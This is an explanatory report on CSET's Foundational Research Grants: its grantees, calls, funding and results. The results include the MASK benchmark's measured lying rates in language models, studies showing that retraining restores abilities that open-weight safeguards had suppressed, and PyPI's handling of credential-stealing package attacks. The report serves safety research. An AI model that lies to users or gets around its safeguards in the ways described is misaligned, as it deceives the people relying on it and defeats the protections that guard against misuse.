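# Researchers and projects funded by CSET's Foundational Research Grants, and what they produced

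## The grant program and its nine listed grants

Foundational Research Grants (FRG) is a program of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. The program funds outside technical teams to study questions about artificial intelligence that could matter for national security over the long term. As of July 2026, CSET lists nine grants, all to universities or nonprofit organizations. Their subjects range from deception by AI systems to security reports about Python software.

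CSET opened in 2019 and does most of its research itself, with a staff of about 50, according to an interview with its executive director excerpted in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*. In a typical in-house project, described in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), analysts reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI to see which companies supply the military. That work takes linguists, data engineers and people who know the policy debate. CSET uses FRG to pay for research that requires people who run experiments on models, such as testing whether a language model's stated confidence deserves trust. The program's staff also co-hosted a 2024 workshop on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

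Helen Toner directs FRG, with support from Andrea Guerrero. Toner has also run the center since September 2, 2025, when she succeeded Dewey Murdick, as CSET announced in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. By August 2026 the center had dropped "interim" from her title. The site's menu of initiatives still listed the program in mid-September 2026, when the center updated a job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*.

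### What the program wants to find out

CSET names four areas of interest and has explained one of them, assurance, at the greatest length. Assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers have assurance methods for conventional software, and for autonomous machines that do a specific task in a specific environment, where testers can work through the conditions the machine will meet. A chatbot or coding assistant built on a large neural network fits neither case, because nobody wrote its behavior line by line and its users can ask it for almost anything. In 2023 CSET saw no established approach that suited such systems and wanted to know whether one was likely to appear and how soon.

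External scrutiny of AI systems is a separate area. Private companies hold the most capable systems, and giving outsiders access to check them can expose users' data, trade secrets or the model itself. CSET is interested in technical tools that allow these checks with less risk of exposure, including privacy-preserving software and features built into hardware, and in how well they work in practice.

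The broadest area is "frontier AI risks and regulations." A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Much of the difficulty comes from this generality, because a developer can test a single-purpose system on its one purpose but cannot list in advance everything a general model can do.

Under security and nonproliferation, CSET wants work that helps developers stop unauthorized people from obtaining or using their systems. None of the nine grants has this as its stated purpose. The grant to the Python Software Foundation concerns the security of a software repository, not AI models.

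### The nine grants and what ties an output to them

For each grant, CSET lists the recipient and a one-line purpose, but no amount, start date, or titles of papers or tools. Connecting an output to a grant therefore requires further evidence, usually a funding acknowledgement in the paper or announcement, but sometimes a statement elsewhere by the grantee or by CSET. A matching subject is not enough to link a grantee's paper to the grant, because university researchers often hold several grants at once, and any of them could have paid for the work.

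The table gives the purposes in CSET's words, and its last column covers only what CSET itself has stated.

| Grantee | Institution | Purpose | Main output, where CSET identifies one | Tie to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer | Stanford University | The progress and outlook for the reliability of AI systems | A study of how to measure the reliability of machine-learning systems | Firm: CSET credits its own funding |
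| Python Software Foundation | Python Software Foundation | Work to improve security incident reporting infrastructure for the Python Package Index | Reporting infrastructure for the index | Fairly firm: the purpose describes the product, though CSET names no specific tool |
| OpenMined | OpenMined | Work supporting the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes | A 2024 test exercise between Anthropic and the UK government | Loose: CSET calls OpenMined "FRG-funded" but does not say that FRG paid for the exercise |
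| Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety | Measuring and mitigating AI deception | None | Depends on acknowledgements in the team's papers |
| Peter Henderson | Princeton University | The safety of different model release strategies | None | Depends on acknowledgements in the team's papers |
| Tim G. J. Rudner | New York University | Quantifying uncertainty in large language models | None | Depends on acknowledgements in the team's papers |
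| Percy Liang and Daniel Ho | Stanford University | Understanding what type of model access is needed to meaningfully audit frontier models | None | Depends on acknowledgements in the team's papers |
| Partnership on AI | Partnership on AI | A framework for post-deployment monitoring of AI agents | The framework | Fairly firm: the purpose describes the product, though CSET gives no title |
| Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett | UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and its AI Security Initiative | Defining intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI systems | None by title | Depends on the Berkeley team's own statements |

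The Stanford reliability study has the clearest link to the grant program. In a notice listed on CSET's *Helen Toner* staff page, the center describes the study as "supported by CSET funding". This wording refers to the center rather than the program, but the university and subject match the first entry on the program's list, so there is little doubt that the program funded the study.

OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds tools that let outsiders study data or models without taking a copy. The program's list gives the purpose of its grant as the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. Under the heading of FRG, CSET's 2024 annual report describes a different project, OpenMined's exercise with the AI company Anthropic and the UK government, in which new infrastructure let outsiders examine a proprietary model without compromising privacy, security or intellectual property. It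 is unclear whether FRG paid for this exercise. The grant may have paid for software that both projects used, or the exercise may have had other funding.

Even a proper acknowledgement usually establishes only that some of FRG's money went into the work. It rarely gives the share of the cost that FRG covered, so when a paper lists FRG beside four other funders, FRG may have paid for a twentieth of the work or nearly all of it. It also doesn't usually separate salaries from computing time, or show whether the researchers would have done the project anyway.

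### Three calls for research ideas

CSET has published three calls for project proposals from outside teams. The first, the 2023 *Call for research ideas* on assurance, described FRG as a new program and offered up to $750,000 per project over 6 to 24 months. Principal investigators had to work at a university or a nonprofit research organization. Indirect costs, the overhead an institution charges for administration and buildings, could be no more than 10% of the budget.

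Selection had four stages:

- Applicants sent an expression of interest of one or two pages, due August 1, 2023, with a rough cost estimate and short statements of goals, approach and relevance.
- CSET invited some of them to develop the idea over one to three informal calls with the program's leaders.
- Those it then selected wrote a proposal of about four to six pages, due October 24, with milestones and a budget.
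- Reviewers chose projects for feasibility and relevance, with decisions due by December 5.

CSET sought research on whether engineers could assure small machine-learning components with one function in one context much better than large general-purpose models. It thought they could, but it did not require applicants to agree. It invited arguments that this gap in assurance would last, that modest extensions of existing methods would close it, that closing it would need new methods, or that it did not exist. It also wanted to know which known failures engineers could fix over time and which were fundamental to this kind of system, because the outlook for safety-critical use depends heavily on the answer. For example, language models make things up, and small deliberate changes to an input can fool many classifiers. Projects that only raised a score on an existing safety benchmark were less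 likely to get money, unless the applicants could connect the result to that larger question.

The 2024 call, CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* on frontier model releases, kept the $750,000 ceiling, the 10% cap and the four stages. Expressions of interest were due on July 3, 2024, and CSET planned to make its selections by October 4. The call gave the minimum duration as three months in one place and six months in another. CSET also welcomed requests for much smaller sums, such as funding to write a position paper.

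The problem here was how a developer should decide the terms on which others can use a new model. CSET saw a much wider range of options than the open and closed releases that public debate had tended to focus on. An open-weight model is one whose developer posts its weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, online for anyone to download and modify. A closed release keeps access to the weights heavily restricted. CSET asked for frameworks for assessing risk before release. It also asked for prototypes that combine benefits of open and closed models, such as remote audits, or methods that make a model harder to retrain for harmful ends. Its third request was for ways to monitor use after release and respond to abuse, which it thought people tended to neglect. Beyond commentary, CSET wanted tools that outsiders could use to hold companies to account and that developers with fewer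 resources could use as well.

The third call concerns internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 workshop paper, defines internally deployed models by the privileged tasks they perform, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. It argues that policymakers and the public see too little of this use to measure the risks. Rules that begin to apply when a product reaches customers miss a model that the company has already been using for research for months.

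CSET gives no amount or deadline for this call on its program page. Grantable, a commercial site that collects funding opportunities, includes the call's title in its entry *Foundational Research Grants*. The entry was last updated on May 23, 2025, which suggests that CSET had published the call by then. It also lists a maximum of $1,000,000 and a rolling deadline, but these may not apply here, because the entry covers FRG as a whole and does not tie the maximum to this call. In July 2026 CSET still marked the call as in progress and had linked none of the nine grants to it.

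At least two of the nine grants cannot have come from the calls. The Python Software Foundation announced its grant in June 2023, and the Stanford team's reliability paper came out in July 2023. The first expressions of interest were not due until August 1, and CSET planned to make selections in December. CSET has not described how it chose these two projects.

CSET does not name a call for the other seven grants. It reported that FRG selected a new cohort at the end of 2024 for work on model releases, but it did not name the grantees. Henderson's grant on release strategies fits that description well, and the Partnership on AI's monitoring framework resembles something the 2024 call asked for. The Berkeley work on risk thresholds could also belong to that cohort. These are guesses based on subject matter, and they are weak because the calls were broad enough to fit many projects.

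The sizes of individual awards are also missing. The $750,000 figure is the maximum for projects under two of the calls, so it doesn't show how much any grantee received. When CSET announced Toner's appointment, it described the grantmaking she had led as "multimillion dollar" but gave no total.

### Where the money comes from

CSET depends on donors outside the university. It began with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization where Toner had worked before joining the center. Open Philanthropy explained the January 2019 grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and that some of the most important risks from advanced AI came from accidents and unintended effects. The FRG program came later, but its interest in assurance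 is close to that concern.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and a larger grant that August. Open Philanthropy lists the August grant as $38.92 million over three years, while CSET announced an increase of $42 million. Neither explains the difference. By either figure, the three grants total more than $100 million, which CSET expected to cover 2019 to 2025.

CSET's 2024 report listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more, with the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation among the donors in the next band down. Open Philanthropy is not on CSET's list of donors who made gifts in 2025. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, at $1 million or more each. CSET may still have had money left from earlier gifts, which a list of one year's gifts would not show.

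Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions and CSET's donor list don't show which money pays for FRG. The August 2021 grant is a plausible source, because Open Philanthropy gave it as general support, with CSET's work on security and AI particularly in mind. But CSET told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that much of the money would go to its main operations, including staff and research capacity (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). The source is of some practical interest because FRG pays for tools that let outsiders examine AI companies' systems, and CSET's recent donors include Microsoft, Google.org and the chipmaker Nvidia. CSET says it accepts money only from parties that respect its intellectual independence, but it has not published a breakdown showing whether any company's money goes to FRG.

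## Experiments on reliability, uncertainty, deception and model release

Four of the nine grants went to people who test models in experiments: the Stanford reliability team, Tim Rudner, the Center for AI Safety and Peter Henderson. One Stanford paper and one Princeton paper name FRG in their acknowledgements. Rudner and the Center for AI Safety have also published on the subjects of their grants, but FRG may not have paid for those papers.

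### Measuring reliability at Stanford

Researchers have often improved one property of a machine-learning system, such as its accuracy or its resistance to attack, without checking the effect on others. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso, Karamadian and colleagues measured five properties together on more than 500 image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. They scored each property from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. FRG supported the work, according to the acknowledgements.

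| Score | What it measures | How the team calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers on new images from the same source as the training images | Share of images classified correctly |
| Robustness to distribution shift | How much accuracy survives when the images differ from the training data | Accuracy on shifted images ÷ ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | How much accuracy survives tiny changes designed to cause errors | Accuracy under attack ÷ ordinary accuracy |
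| Calibration | The match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right | 1 − (average calibration error ÷ 0.5), over ordinary and shifted images |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Whether the system can flag images that have nothing to do with its task | Average AUROC of four detection methods |

The team measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. A model that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time has an error of 0.10, which gives a calibration score of 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

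The two robustness scores are ratios, so a model that is right on only 40% of images, shifted or not, gets a perfect 1.0 for robustness to distribution shift. Its low accuracy affects only the first score.

The overall score is a weighted average of the five scores. Corso and colleagues wrote that the application should determine the weights, but they used equal ones throughout. With equal weights, a hypothetical model that scores 0.75 for accuracy, 0.80 for distribution shift, 0.20 for adversarial robustness, 0.80 for calibration and 0.85 for detection would average 0.68. A model that scores 0.68 on everything would have the same average, although an attacker could easily defeat the first model.

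The test tasks came from WILDS, a public benchmark for changes in data that happen in real use. Models had to recognize 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, sort satellite images into 62 types of land use, and spot the spread of breast cancer in tissue samples. The shifted images came from different cameras, later years and different hospitals, and the team added a set of artificially corrupted images. The team used 234 trained models that were already public, trained another 287, and published its code.

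The five scores were mostly independent. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Corso and colleagues had first subtracted the average for each family of training methods, so differences between families could not produce a correlation by themselves. In the clearest exception, models that handled shifted images better also tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks. Someone choosing between models can therefore learn little from a high accuracy figure about how a model will behave under attack or how far to trust its confidence.

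Some methods still improved several scores at once. Combining models into an ensemble raised the overall score by about 0.12 on average across the tasks. Fine-tuning a model already trained on a large set of other images added about 0.08, as did data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). These gains compare the best model in each family with the best baseline, so a typical model may gain less. Only adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, made models substantially and consistently harder to fool. It took about ten times as long and reduced accuracy on the wildlife task.

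The study sets no pass mark, which is its biggest limit for anyone writing rules. Corso and colleagues left one out because the acceptable failure rate depends on the setting. Aviation standards can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while doctors accept much higher rates when the alternative treatment is also risky. The team tested only image classifiers, on three tasks. Several of the study's definitions are hard to apply to language models, because a model's answers do not come from a fixed list and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

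### Rudner's work on uncertainty in language models

Rudner, then at New York University and now at the University of Toronto, lists a $700,000 Foundational Research Grant dated June 2024 on a personal homepage. The grant is unlikely to have come from the 2024 call, whose first deadline was in July, but its amount and subject would fit the 2023 call on assurance. The homepage doesn't list which papers the grant funded.

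Rudner, who is also an AI Fellow at CSET, wrote *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024) with FRG's director, Helen Toner. The brief introduces uncertainty quantification, the attempt to train systems that "know what they don't know." CSET published it in the month of the grant, so it is more likely background to the funded work than a result of it.

One of Rudner's later papers extends calibration from image classifiers to written answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question several times and used a second model to group the answers by meaning. For example, "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in one group, and "Jessica" in another. In the simplest version, the model's confidence in a meaning is the share of answers in that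 group. If seven of ten answers mean Shylock, the confidence is 0.7, and a calibrated model would be right on about 70% of such questions.

Earlier work had mostly checked whether a model's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Confidence scores can have this property and still be misleading. For example, a model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8 discriminates perfectly, but none of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

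Lamb and colleagues tested a correction called temperature scaling. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number before this conversion. A number above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and makes the model less confident. The Stanford team had already found that temperature scaling nearly always improved the calibration of image classifiers without changing their answers.

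Tuning this number on a set of practice questions improved both calibration and discrimination in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also worked better than more elaborate methods, including one that learns a separate temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues think the per-token method fits to filler words that carry little meaning. The experiments covered short factual questions, whose answers are fairly easy to group by meaning.

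Long answers need a different approach, since two essays can agree on most points and differ on a few. In *Embedding Trust*, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) started from the idea that a model that has learned a subject will give similar accounts of it each time. They generated several answers to the same prompt, turned each into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content), and measured how widely the vectors spread.

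The calculation uses a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of N answers. After rescaling, the table's eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is −Σ λ log λ ÷ log N. The score ranges from 0, when all the answers point in the same direction, to 1, when they are all at right angles. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 score about 0.47. A higher score predicts more factual errors.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues built a dataset of about 65,450 answers on 1,182 topics. Each answer contained 25 to 60 distinct claims, which a language model checked against Wikipedia. They also tested the method on book summaries. On answers of about 500 words, their score predicted the share of true claims better than every other measure they tried. The score does not show which claims are false, and they present it as a first check that takes few resources, to be used before someone verifies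 individual claims.

The method also has the weakness that a model looks trustworthy if it repeats the same mistake every time, and more samples won't fix this. *U-Space* (2026) points to evidence that answer length is strongly associated with both uncertainty estimates and correctness, so estimators across the field may partly be measuring length. Bhardwaj and colleagues aimed for the same answer length within each main dataset, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

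A good estimate of uncertainty helps users only if the model communicates it to them. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Rudner, notes that language models often state false claims assertively, and compares the wording of models' answers with their underlying uncertainty. Such claims may be honest mistakes, but the Center for AI Safety's grant concerns those that are not.

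### The Center for AI Safety's honesty benchmark

The Center for AI Safety's work that most closely matches its grant on deception is MASK, an honesty test the nonprofit built with the company Scale AI. The acknowledgements in the March 2025 paper thank two colleagues for guidance and computing support but do not mention CSET or FRG, so MASK counts only as work by a grantee on the same subject.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Many tests described as honesty tests reward a model for knowing more facts, so larger models appear more honest than they are. MASK defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. By this definition, a model that believes a popular myth and repeats it is inaccurate but has not lied.

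Whether language models have beliefs is a disputed question, and Ren and colleagues used a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward a different one. The test has three steps:

- The model gets a prompt that creates a reason to state something false, for example a request for a press statement in which the true facts would be inconvenient.
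- It then gets neutral questions about the same fact, three times in the same form and, for yes-or-no facts, twice more in an indirect form.
- A second language model extracts the factual claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

The intent to mislead comes from the design of the scenarios, and the test does not check for it separately. The dataset has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers cannot train on them. When people labeled 150 examples, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

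Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate among the ten models in the paper's main ranking. None of the ten was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often dodged the question instead of lying. In a follow-up, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the benchmark detects lying and not just confusion.

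Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 between compute and accuracy and −0.60 between compute and honesty. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation. When a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, MASK records no belief and therefore no lie. Small models are inconsistent more often, which raises their honesty scores.

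Evasion raises a similar problem, because the main score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model can improve it by evading more. Suppose a model is honest in 40 cases, lies in 30 and evades in 30. Its MASK score is 70%, but it is honest in only 57% of the cases where it doesn't evade. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a score that ignores evasive answers. One of the benchmark's authors replied that an appendix has a related measure, which drops the cases without a belief but keeps the evasions. The team had not made it the main score because it would compare models on different sets of examples.

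The grant also aims to reduce deception. Ren and colleagues tested two methods on small Llama 2 models. Both gave modest gains in honesty, but neither came close to eliminating lies. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward the patterns it shows when prompted to be honest raised the score by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

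The published lying rates are for models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the test is still in use. Scale AI maintains a public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*. Developers and researchers with access to the dataset can run the test from Inspect Evals' *MASK* page, part of a library of model evaluations on a UK government GitHub account. Government testers can therefore use MASK, but this doesn't show that any official decision has relied on it.

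### Henderson and the durability of safeguards

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users and cut some of them off. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control, and only the protections built into the model remain. Standard training to refuse harmful requests is a weak protection because a little further training can undo it. Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive modification. Whether these work matters a great deal for Henderson's research on the safety of different release strategies.

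*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested two of these safeguards. FRG supported Henderson, one of the paper's ten authors, while the two lead authors had fellowships and grants from OpenAI. The timing also suggests that FRG played a limited role. The team was consulting sources for the paper in September 2024, and CSET selected its cohort on model releases at the end of that year. If Henderson's grant belongs to that cohort, much of the research was probably done before he received it.

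One of the safeguards, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, another FRG grantee, provided computing resources for that project. TAR tries to remove knowledge related to weapons and keep it from returning. The other safeguard, RepNoise, tries to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of such questions after attempts to retrain it.

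Both safeguards worked in some runs and failed in others. Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests five times with the developers' own software, changing only the randomness in the retraining. The developers' published results fell within the range of outcomes, so they were reproducible. But in the worst runs, RepNoise gave almost no protection in several settings. TAR had reduced a model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the worst run of each of three tests, the score rose back above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

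In both cases, the suppressed abilities largely returned after training on material that did not contain the information meant to be removed, so the knowledge had probably never left the model. For an early version of TAR, just changing the format of the questions and reading the full answers raised the score from 25% to more than 45%. A later version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

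Qi and colleagues also objected to how the developers summarized their results. The main figure for TAR was an average over 28 simulated attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach. Only two of the 28 were of the most effective type, so its success barely affected the average. An average over five reliability scores can hide a weakness in the same way, but the problem is worse here because an attacker can choose the method that works.

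The study covers two safeguards on fairly small models, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defenses may still make misuse harder. They recommend that developers claim only what they have tested. They compare such claims to burglary ratings for safes, one common rating being that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had identified this gap in knowledge before the paper came out. In *Public Safety*, part of its 2024 report on open-weight models, it wrote that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited. Qi and colleagues cite the report as a sign of official concern about misuse.

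*Deep Ignorance* (2025), which cites the Princeton paper, filters a model's initial training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also cites the Princeton paper, and concerns the most harm a released model could do. Henderson and two researchers from the Center for AI Safety have since joined a wider group, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, to write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026), which sets out what remains unsolved.

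A team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that people could still modify every one to bypass its protections, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should probably assume that some users will use it without its safeguards.

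## Tools used on live platforms: PyPI malware reports and audits of recommendation systems

Two of the grants supported software that ran on live internet services. The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, changed how people report malicious code on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site Python users install software packages from. OpenMined built tools that let researchers study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion without receiving the companies' data.

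### How malicious packages spread

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, and a single command installs it. The package's code then runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can collect passwords and access keys and send them to an attacker. Most attackers publish a new package, often with a name similar to a popular package's. Others steal a developer's access key and add malicious code to a package that many people already use. Attackers can use the keys they collect to tamper with more packages. PyPI's administrators removed more than 12,000 projects in 2022, mostly for malware.

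Before the grant, people reported malware by email to a group of four administrators, most of them volunteers. One of the four would read the message, inspect the package and its owner's history, usually delete the project, and write back. This process did not scale easily or handle duplicate reports, and it made response times hard to measure, according to Mohanan, in *Announcing the launch of PyPI Malware Reporting and Response project*. It also ruled out automatic takedowns. The foundation planned to spend CSET's money over a year on six aims:

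- build an interface through which other software can submit reports
- give administrators better tools to view, group and handle reports
- collect data about reports and identify trusted reporters
- define measures of good reporting and of handling time
- set criteria for removing packages automatically when reporters agree, and for removals that administrators can undo
- highlight trusted reporters and the quality of their reports

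### From a shared inbox to automatic quarantine

The first change, in September 2023, was a shared inbox. Reports still came by email, but administrators could now assign, label and close them, so they were less likely to miss one or answer the same one twice.

Mike Fiedler, PyPI's security engineer, then built reporting into the site. His system stores each report as an "Observation", a structured note attached to a project, a release or a file. In March 2024 PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* announced two ways to submit one. Any logged-in user can press a button on a project's page, give a reason and link to the suspicious lines of code. Selected security researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can send reports directly from their own scanning software. PyPI also began keeping reports after deleting a project, whereas previously the evidence had disappeared with the package.

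Administrators can rarely restore a deleted project, so deletion is a drastic response to a report that may be wrong. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an intermediate step. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installation tools read, and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can release it with nothing lost. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They released one, whose owner had broken the rules by hiding how its code worked but later fixed the problem, and deleted the rest. Since 2025, installation tools and sites that copy PyPI have been able to read a project's quarantine status and warn users.

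In 2024, PyPI had only one full-time security worker, so a report sent on a Saturday night could wait. Fiedler therefore proposed automatically quarantining a project when, for example, two Observers reported it, or one Observer and one ordinary user. Requiring more than one report makes it harder for a single mistaken or hostile person to take down a legitimate project. The automatic system was working by 2026 and gives extra weight to trusted reporters. PyPI has promised to explain the exact rule, but none of Fiedler's posts had done so as of November 2026.

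### Did responses get faster?

PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* took its baseline from 1,303 email threads that arrived between March and mid-August 2023. Administrators finished most of them within about eight hours. That time is a rough measure because it ran from the first message in a thread to the last and included some messages unrelated to malware.

PyPI then compared the first 31 conversations in the shared inbox with 59 from the last two weeks of the old system. The share that administrators answered within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, and waits of more than 12 hours fell from 10% to none. But the share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%. These samples are too small for firm conclusions. About six conversations under the old system had waited more than 12 hours, and if six such waits were distributed at random among all 90 conversations, all six would be in the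 old-system group about 7% of the time.

In August 2024, PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* reviewed the first year. Administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours. More than 95% of those took under a minute of someone's time, so most of the delay must have been the wait for an administrator to look. The slowest case on one chart took about 6,000 minutes, more than four days, over the July 4 holiday weekend. The new channels had brought in 498 reports through the button and 403 through the interface for researchers since March. Of the 76 reporters, three had each sent more than 200.

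The site handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, and all within four days, according to PyPI (2025). The 24-hour figure is about the same as the year before, which may still be a good result because the workload kept growing. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 reports since the previous year's conference, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that Fiedler was still the only full-time safety hire. These figures can't show how PyPI would have coped without the new tools.

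### The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks

Two attacks in 2026 tested the system on packages that people already trusted. LiteLLM is a library for calling language models from many companies, and Telnyx is a library for a communications service. Attackers obtained publishing keys through a compromised security tool and released versions of both packages that stole credentials. The times below come from PyPI's *Incident Report*.

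| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| What led to quarantine | 13 user reports, which sped up the administrators' review | Reports from trusted reporters, which triggered it automatically |

Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, or about 780 times a minute. At that rate, an immediate quarantine after the first report would have prevented roughly 56,000 downloads. The rest happened before that report, so better handling of reports could not have prevented them.

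The automatic quarantine took longer than the manual one, but two cases are too few to show that automation is slower. LiteLLM had many users to notice a problem, and the automatic rule takes effect only after enough trusted people have reported a package. The automatic rule's main advantage is that it works when no administrator is available.

The attacks also exposed a weakness in the original design, which quarantines a whole project and so blocks its older, safe versions. In 2024 PyPI put off quarantining single releases because it thought a bad release of an established project would be rare, but LiteLLM and Telnyx, both established projects, later had bad releases.

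PyPI now advises users to set their installation tools to ignore anything published in the last few days, which gives people who report malware time to find it. Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker with a stolen key cannot add malicious code to an old release. PyPI knew of no attacks of this kind.

### How much of this CSET paid for

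The reporting system depended on both CSET and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing company, and the foundation credits both. Amazon funded Fiedler's job, and Fiedler wrote much of the software. Fiedler also spent the last months of 2023 making two-factor authentication compulsory for people who publish on PyPI, which makes their accounts harder to hijack. That work was not one of the CSET project's aims.

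CSET's year of funding, which began in June 2023, covered the shared inbox, the report button and the researchers' interface. Quarantine came into use around the end of that year, and automatic quarantine came later. By 2026 Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, was supporting Fiedler and a second security engineer. CSET probably deserves most credit for getting the reporting system started, and much less for the quarantine of Telnyx three years later.

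Others have since paid for related work. PyPI (2026) announced that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded a second security audit of the site. The audit produced 14 findings, two of them serious. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Anthropic has also given money for Python security, and PyPI plans to scan packages automatically. According to PubKGroup's news summary, the Python Software Foundation withdrew from a $1.5 million US National Science Foundation grant because of the Trump administration's restrictions on diversity programs.

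The project has had little known contact with US policymakers. In November 2023 the foundation answered a Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency request for information on open-source security, and Fiedler led the sections on PyPI. The response predates the report button and does not show that the agency used the tools.

### The Christchurch Call initiative

OpenMined's project also dealt with harm on a public platform, but the evidence belonged to private companies. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The governments and companies that joined the resulting Christchurch Call promised, among other things, to examine whether recommendation algorithms lead people toward terrorist and violent extremist content. Outside researchers could not easily check this, because the companies' records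 contain trade secrets and users' personal data.

New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in September 2022 and chose OpenMined to build the software. They expected the first project to take about nine months and cost about $1.5 million, according to the announcement reproduced in Hearn's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). Microsoft pledged $500,000 toward OpenMined's funding. CSET was not among the partners named at the launch.

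Twitter was supposed to provide the first test by letting outsiders repeat its study of how its algorithm amplified content, but the published results cover LinkedIn and Dailymotion instead. Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that Meta, Google and TikTok did not join the initiative.

### Asking questions of data without receiving it

OpenMined's main tool is PySyft, a free software library for Python. An audit with it takes five steps:

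1. The company loads the data onto a PySyft server that it controls.
2. It gives the researcher mock data with the same structure.
3. The researcher writes and tests an analysis on the mock data, then submits the code with an explanation.
4. The company reviews the request and approves or refuses it.
5. The server runs approved code on the real data and returns only the result.

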